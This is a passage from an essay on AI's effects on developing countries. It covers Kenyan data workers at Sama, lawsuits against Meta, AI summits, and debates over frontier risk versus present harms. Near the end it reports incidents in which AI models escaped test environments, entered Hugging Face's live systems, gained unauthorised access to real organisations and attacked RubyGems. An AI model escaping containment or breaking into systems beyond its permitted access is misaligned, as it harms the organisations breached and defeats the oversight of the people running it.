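More recent surveys cover working conditions, but their samples are much weaker. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* is a 2025 survey of 81 data workers. Of these, 78 were content moderators, 18 of whom had also labelled data, and only three had done labelling alone. Among the Sama workers whose contracts specified six to eight hours a day, 11 (46%) said they worked longer. At Majorel, another outsourcing company in Nairobi, most worked the hours in their contracts. Seven people said they had no contract.

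These answers support the complaint about bad conditions, at least at Sama, and the contrast with Majorel suggests that the job does not require long hours. But 67 of the 81 respondents were unemployed when they answered, and people who have lost a job may remember it less kindly. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) surveyed 134 Kenyan data workers in December 2025 and has a similar problem, since it recruited them through a messaging channel run by a workers' collective. Surveys like these can show that a problem exists but not how common it is across the industry.

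### Three groups of workers

It is easy to run together the three groups of Sama workers who have been in the news.

| Group | Work | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's labellers, about three dozen people | Labelled text about sexual abuse, hate speech and violence | Sama cancelled the contracts in February 2022 |
| Facebook's moderators, about 200 jobs | Reviewed users' posts, including videos of killings and child abuse | Sama said in January 2023 that it would not renew the contract |
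| Staff on a later Meta contract, 1,108 people | Work that included reviewing footage from smart glasses | Meta ended the contract and Sama announced redundancies in April 2026 |

The moderators, not OpenAI's labellers, brought the main lawsuits. Nothias describes two labour cases in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*. Daniel Motaung, a South African former moderator, sued Sama and Facebook's owner Meta in May 2022, alleging human trafficking, irregular pay, poor mental health support and union busting. In March 2023, 183 moderators sued over their dismissal. They said Meta had told Majorel, which took over the moderation work, not to hire anyone from Sama.

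Many of these moderators came from other African countries and had no work permit once the job ended. One of them, called Wabe in Hellerstein's *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (2023), had taught science to university students before he joined Sama. A worker who may have to leave the country if he quits has little bargaining power, which is the kind of vulnerability Wood has in mind.

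Meta argued that it was not based in Kenya and did not employ the moderators. The labour court disagreed and held that Meta was the moderators' "true employer", partly because they worked in Facebook's own software. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal let both cases go ahead. These rulings concern whom the workers can sue and don't establish that Meta or Sama mistreated anyone. Capital News reported that in February 2026 the court postponed a ruling in both cases, delaying the trial. Another 30 former moderators are suing Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings, or 120 million each, according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.

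In May 2023 more than 150 moderators who worked on content for Meta, OpenAI and TikTok's owner ByteDance formed what the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre calls Africa's first content moderators' union. A union could help workers in the position of OpenAI's labellers, who could either accept Sama's terms or have no job. But a union can bargain only with a company that accepts that it employs the workers, so the dispute over who employs the moderators affects their wages as well as their damages.

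### The end of Sama

To get away from disturbing material, Sama announced in January 2023 that it would leave content moderation and language work and concentrate on labelling images and video. But the AI Incident Database records reports that Meta sent Sama media from its AI smart glasses, and that workers saw people undressing, using the bathroom and having sex, some of whom didn't know they had been filmed. The reports led to lawsuits and regulatory inquiries, and Meta paused the work and then ended the contract.

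Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reported that Sama had tried and failed to keep the work. The company offered counselling and help with the transition, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*. The episode shows that even a formal job can be insecure when it depends on one foreign client. The trial's last interviews took place while Sama was still hiring, so its estimate of the gains doesn't include this risk.

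TIME (2026) reported on 9 November 2026 that Sama was liquidating, citing lawsuits. The lawsuits may well have contributed, but Sama had also lost its contract with Meta seven months earlier. Anyone who wins damages from Sama will probably have to claim them alongside its other creditors, so it matters a great deal whether Meta is also liable. The Oversight Lab, a human rights group that works on technology in Africa, has called for compensation for data workers and tighter regulation of outsourcing. It argues that the present model leaves workers pursuing a contractor, as Ngugi (2026) reports in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*.

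### Colonial history and the Kenyan government

None of this evidence tests whether the unfairness comes from colonial history. English is one fairly direct link. Sama's course required good English, and the company employed people in Kenya, Uganda and India, all once under British rule. The spread of English helps explain why the work went to these countries, but not why it paid so little. If anything, English skills should raise wages. A simpler explanation for the low pay is that applicants had few other options. In the trial, 30% of those who got no help from Sama were still unemployed at the end. Colonial rule may be one reason Nairobi has so few good jobs.

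The Kenyan government wants more of these jobs. President William Ruto attended the opening of Sama's new headquarters in Nairobi while former moderators were still waiting for their pay, one of them wrote in Tech Policy Press. In *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, Gathimba (2026) argues that the government's eagerness for outsourcing work has effectively put it on Meta's side.

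The court case that Gathimba describes gives the government a reason to worry. Two Ethiopians and a Kenyan rights group accuse Facebook of amplifying hatred during the war in Tigray. The case is not about working conditions, but the High Court took it because moderators at a centre in Nairobi were reviewing Facebook's content when it was filed. A foreign company could conclude that hiring Kenyan moderators, even through a contractor, exposes it to Kenyan courts, and move the work to a country where it is harder to sue.

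## Does a focus on frontier risk sideline developing countries?

Critics often complain that international debate gives too much attention to runaway AI and too little to harms like those OpenAI's labellers described in Nairobi, which have already happened. No AI system has yet permanently escaped human control. The complaint combines three claims. The first, exclusion, is that poorer countries have few seats where governments and experts discuss the rules. The second, displacement, is that talk of frontier risk draws attention and money away from present harms. The third, priority, is that present harms to the South matter at least as much as the existential risks people usually discuss. Any of these could be true without the others, since a summit could include every country and still focus on bioweapons.

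### Seats at the table

Developing countries were on the margins of the AI ethics debate before the present worry about frontier AI. Mohamed and colleagues cite a 2019 review of AI ethics guidelines by Anna Jobin and others, which found that Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were under-represented. The guidelines of that period mostly dealt with issues such as fairness, privacy and transparency, so a focus on frontier risk can't explain why these regions were under-represented.

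In the same year, India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign the Osaka Track, a G20 declaration on data flows between countries, because they did not see their interests and priorities in it. All three are G20 members, so they already had seats. They objected to the text itself, and refusing to sign was one way to use what power they had. The dispute had nothing to do with dangerous AI.

Some people who worry about frontier risk also complain that their own field sidelines developing countries. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, observe that most work on governing catastrophic AI risk covers only the United States, China and Europe. They cite a hiring round in which Open Philanthropy, then the field's largest funder, preferred specialists in American, European, British and Chinese policy. They want more Southern countries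 involved in governing these risks.

Britain limited the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, to the most advanced models. According to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, nine of the participating countries belonged to none of the main groups that had been discussing AI (the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI). These included Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda. In this respect, the summit was more open to developing countries than earlier forums with broader agendas, even though it focused on frontier risk. Civil society groups had less access. Most of those in London met at the British Library because they were not on the guest list, and many said that corporate interests had co-opted AI safety.

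India hosted a later summit in the same series, by then renamed the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. The declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers. Only 12 of the 90 countries are African, and neither Nigeria nor South Africa is among them. The declaration covers affordable access to AI, skills, science, energy efficiency and security, mostly through voluntary measures, and does not use the words "risk", "safety" or "frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that the week produced few binding commitments and left some who hoped for a real shift in governance with mixed feelings.

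The agenda had clearly changed between the two summits, but it's hard to know how much of the change came from giving Southern countries seats. A host has a lot of say over a summit's theme, and the United States had moved in the same direction. Brookings describes the Trump administration's approach as voluntary and focused on adoption, so a declaration without the word "risk" probably suited the US government as well as India's.

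The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, is a better test because every member state could attend. According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, 163 countries sent delegations, and El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the meeting. Brookings reports that governments were the only group in the preparatory consultations whose top priority was capacity-building, which means helping countries develop and govern AI themselves. Most other groups put safety first. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) sided with the governments, calling AI "first and foremost a development issue" for the Global South.

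The results reflect that preference. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the chairs saw views converging: building capacity as well as access, closing divides in infrastructure and skills, protecting human rights and children, and cooperating internationally. Frontier risk stayed on the agenda, since safety was one of the meeting's four themes. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* says participants acknowledged that AI's capabilities were advancing faster than methods for managing its risks.

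Southern civil society got less of what it wanted. In APC's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), two coalitions complained that the many AI summits had failed to deal with the labour, minerals, land and water that the South supplies. They asked the UN to end "AI extractivism", address corporate impunity and invest in public computing power. Only the last request has a clear parallel in the co-chairs' summary, which records calls for more investment in computing, data and skills, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

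Southern governments raised similar themes in September. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told a meeting of Global South countries on the sidelines of the UN General Assembly in New York that AI must not create new divides (Hindustan Times, *AI must not create new divides, Jaishankar tells Global South*, 2026). Leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India, China and South Africa, had just met in New Delhi. MK (2026), in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, an opinion piece in an Indian newspaper, complains that the leaders' declaration called for access, safety and cooperation but not for restraint on frontier development.

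More seats seem to have helped move access and capacity up the agenda, but they have done much less to change what companies do. Participants at a Brookings event in July disagreed about the Geneva meeting for roughly this reason. More than one called it the first real chance for Southern governments to shape global AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract and the next steps unclear.

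### Does frontier risk crowd out present harms?

To show that a focus on frontier risk displaces work on present harms, we would need evidence that those harms would have received more attention or money if people had talked less about frontier risk. Mohamed and colleagues' 2020 criticism of the Asilomar principles doesn't provide this. They asked whose values the principles represented and objected that the drafters did not separate technical safety from social safety. A policing system, for example, could work as its designers intended and still harm the neighbourhood it watches. They also said the drafters ignored the inequalities that spread AI's benefits and risks unevenly, which is a little unfair because the principles do say that AI's benefits should be shared broadly. Mohamed and colleagues wanted safety researchers to give more attention to who gets hurt first, but they did not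 claim that AGI safety had taken money from anything else.

In *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, Aditya Singh and Daniel Vale argue that a focus on frontier risk does displace work on developing countries' problems, because a largely Northern agenda decides what researchers study with limited funds. They wrote the essay in about 2021, as doctoral candidates at Edinburgh and Leiden, for the AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the technology industry. They explain the agenda's appeal with Karin Kuhlemann's idea of "sexy" risks, which are easy to picture, arrive suddenly, involve technology and belong neatly to one academic field. An asteroid has all of these features, and electronic waste in a poor suburb has almost none. This plausibly explains why people find superintelligence interesting, but the essay has no figures on research budgets, so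 it doesn't show that researchers working on electronic waste lost funding.

A related argument is that warnings about extinction worsen present harms by attracting investment to AI. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* repeats a version of this argument, though it accepts that existential risks should not be dismissed altogether. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) replies with a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the investment then made people worry. This seems right about the main cause, but it doesn't rule out that talk of extremely powerful AI also helped companies raise money.

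The best experimental evidence is about public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about the existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, while a control group read none. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much these would matter.

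The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In the first experiment, people also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, by 0.18 points. This increase was smaller in the third experiment and no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, concern about them should have fallen. In every group of the third experiment, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

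One result did suggest that existential headlines distract people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read those headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after the correction. The drop did not appear in the third experiment, which was larger, so the earlier result may well have been due to chance.

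This is good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make ordinary readers forget about bias, but much weaker evidence about institutions. Survey respondents can rate every danger as serious, whereas a foundation with $10 million or a summit with two days has to choose which to address. Reading five headlines is also much less exposure than years of lobbying. The participants lived in two rich countries, and nobody asked them about mining, weapons or data work in the South. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether it occurs in agenda-setting, funding and regulation.

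The New Delhi declaration, which leaves out frontier risk, is a rough test of whether that topic displaces others at summits. If it had been crowding out algorithmic bias and the pay and conditions of data workers, those concerns should have returned. The declaration mentions neither and focuses on access, skills and growth instead. One declaration is weak evidence, especially since the United States and China both had to accept it, but it suggests that data workers face bigger obstacles than competition from people worried about superintelligence.

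### From humanity to a population

Singh and Vale argue that the severity of a risk depends on how exposed and vulnerable people are, as well as on the hazard itself, so an event that a rich country would survive could destroy a poor one. They argue that AI already creates military, economic and environmental hazards for Southern populations, whose colonial past left them with weaker safety nets and institutions. They conclude that these hazards have "equivalent magnitude and moral significance" to the existential risks in the usual literature, and deserve more concern. Their case for giving these hazards priority doesn't depend on whether a focus on frontier risk draws attention away from developing countries.

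The argument is weakest where it moves from humanity to a single population. Existential risk is usually defined as a risk to humanity as a whole. The destruction of one people would be a moral catastrophe, but humanity would still have a future. Singh and Vale can reasonably say that a definition that leaves out the destruction of a people misses something important, but changing the definition doesn't make the two losses equal in size. Human extinction would also kill everyone in the Global South, where most people live.

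Much of the disagreement about priorities is about how likely AI is to cause human extinction, so it might be more useful to compare probabilities. With about 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction means an expected loss of about 80 million lives, even before counting future generations. A one-in-a-million chance means an expected loss of about 8,000, which is fewer than many wars kill. Someone who thinks extinction by AI is that unlikely has a strong reason to put present harms first. But Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of outcomes such as human extinction at 5%.

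Singh and Vale also make an argument that keeps humanity in the definition of existential catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts it as an existential catastrophe if humanity reaches technological maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". Singh and Vale propose that this should include a future that avoids hostile superintelligence by accepting ecological collapse and mass misery in the South. This argument is better, but it works only if the misery is permanent, and they don't show that it would be.

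Singh and Vale's evidence for the three hazards is uneven. On military harm, they cite a UN report that weapons able to find their own targets attacked retreating forces in Libya. They also cite a 2012 study of civilian deaths from drones, but people piloted most drones at that time, so the study is weak evidence of harm from AI. People worried about advanced AI did not ignore military harm, since autonomous weapons were among the main subjects of the Asilomar principles. On the environment, Singh and Vale describe real problems with mining, electronic waste and weak regulation, but they do not estimate how much of the damage comes from AI.

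They expected chatbots to replace call-centre workers in places such as the Philippines, leaving large parts of the population without an income. They cited a report that companies' use of chatbots had risen from under 10% of the time before the pandemic to almost 25%, and could reach 35% by the end of 2021. The jobs did not disappear on that timetable. The Philippine outsourcing industry's association counted about 1.3 million workers in 2020 and about 1.8 million in 2024.

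AI has become much more capable since 2024, so these counts don't show that the jobs are safe now. Equally, not every layoff in outsourcing supports the forecast. Sama's redundancies in Nairobi, for example, followed the loss of a contract rather than the adoption of AI. A proper test for 2025 and 2026 would check whether hiring fell fastest in the tasks that AI does best, such as simple customer queries. If the losses do come, more capable AI will cause them, so Filipino workers have a reason to care what the frontier laboratories build.

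### Southern reasons to worry about the frontier

Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) make this argument at length in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*. They use "highly capable AI" to mean systems that match or surpass people at economically valuable tasks. They describe six dangers: a harsher economy, deadlier armed conflict, more durable dictatorship, manipulation, cultural subordination, and mass death if AI pursues goals that conflict with human well-being. They argue that each is worse in countries that already have a related weakness.

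An autocrat who relies on soldiers has to worry that they will refuse to fire on a crowd or will overthrow him, but a machine he controls would do neither. Courts and data protection laws might restrain him in some countries, but they are weak in many developing ones. Poorer countries are also exposed economically, because they have often grown by selling cheap labour and lose this advantage if companies in richer countries can automate the work at home.

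Five of the six dangers would fit in a decolonial critique of AI, and the economic and military ones resemble those Singh and Vale describe. The two essays differ mainly in the conclusions they draw. Singh and Vale treat the usual existential-risk debate as a distraction from these harms. Abungu and colleagues think the same harms will get much worse as AI improves, so being concerned about AI in general isn't enough. They want Southern governments to appoint expert groups on highly capable AI and form coalitions to press the leading companies and Western states. They think national rules alone would do little, because people can use a virtual private network to reach foreign software.

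They weaken their own argument by saying that nearly every danger "could" happen without estimating how likely it is. It is also unclear how much pressure Southern countries can apply. In their 2023 paper, Abungu and colleagues suggest some sources of influence, including data centres, a record of shaping global rules on climate and medicines, and the workers whose feedback trains AI models. The workers' influence looks doubtful, because those at Sama had little power over what happened after its contracts ended. Southern coalitions in international negotiations seem more promising.

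Singh and Vale called AI apocalypses "far-off", but by late 2026 the smaller failures that people worry might lead to an apocalypse had begun. According to MK, OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped an isolated test and entered Hugging Face's live systems. Anthropic then checked 141,006 test runs and found three in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. MK also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a site that hosts code for Ruby programmers, two months before the Hugging Face incident.

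Three cases in 141,006 runs is a very low rate, and none of these incidents came close to threatening humanity. But they show that AI agents can get out of a test environment and break into someone else's computers, so small-scale loss of control is a present harm. That harm isn't limited to the Global North, because developers in poorer countries also get free models from Hugging Face.

### Who speaks for developing countries

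Neither side can settle this argument by claiming to speak for the whole Global South, because scholars on both sides have written from European universities. Singh and Vale did, and so did Cecil Abungu, a doctoral student at Cambridge with ties to its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, although he also coordinates the ILINA Program, an African research group on AI safety. Where these scholars work doesn't make them wrong about the South.

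Governments mostly want AI access and capacity. Analysts told CNA, in *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026), that wider adoption and managing its consequences are more immediate concerns for India than slowing frontier AI development. MK disagrees, and wants India to call for a temporary, verifiable pause that doesn't lock in the lead of American and Chinese companies. A government's wish for access can also conflict with its citizens' interests. Abungu and colleagues cite concerns that the authorities in Uganda and Zimbabwe use AI to watch journalists, activists and politicians, and these people might prefer their governments to have less access to it.

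People in many developing countries seem keener on AI than the scholars are. Abungu and colleagues cite a 2022 Ipsos survey in which people in developing countries were more optimistic and trusting about AI's effect on their lives. They also cite *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 study by Nicole Gillespie and others, which found higher trust in AI in Brazil, China, India and South Africa than in the global North. Abungu and colleagues see high trust as a vulnerability, because AI systems can more easily manipulate people who trust them, though a minister could take the same findings as a mandate to adopt AI quickly.

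These surveys are a rough guide to Southern opinion. They were conducted before the break-ins of 2026, and online surveys in poorer countries tend to miss people who are offline. We can also infer little about people's priorities from their optimism. A mother in Jakarta may be excited about a cheap AI tutor for her children and still want strict limits on AI that can break into a hospital's computers.
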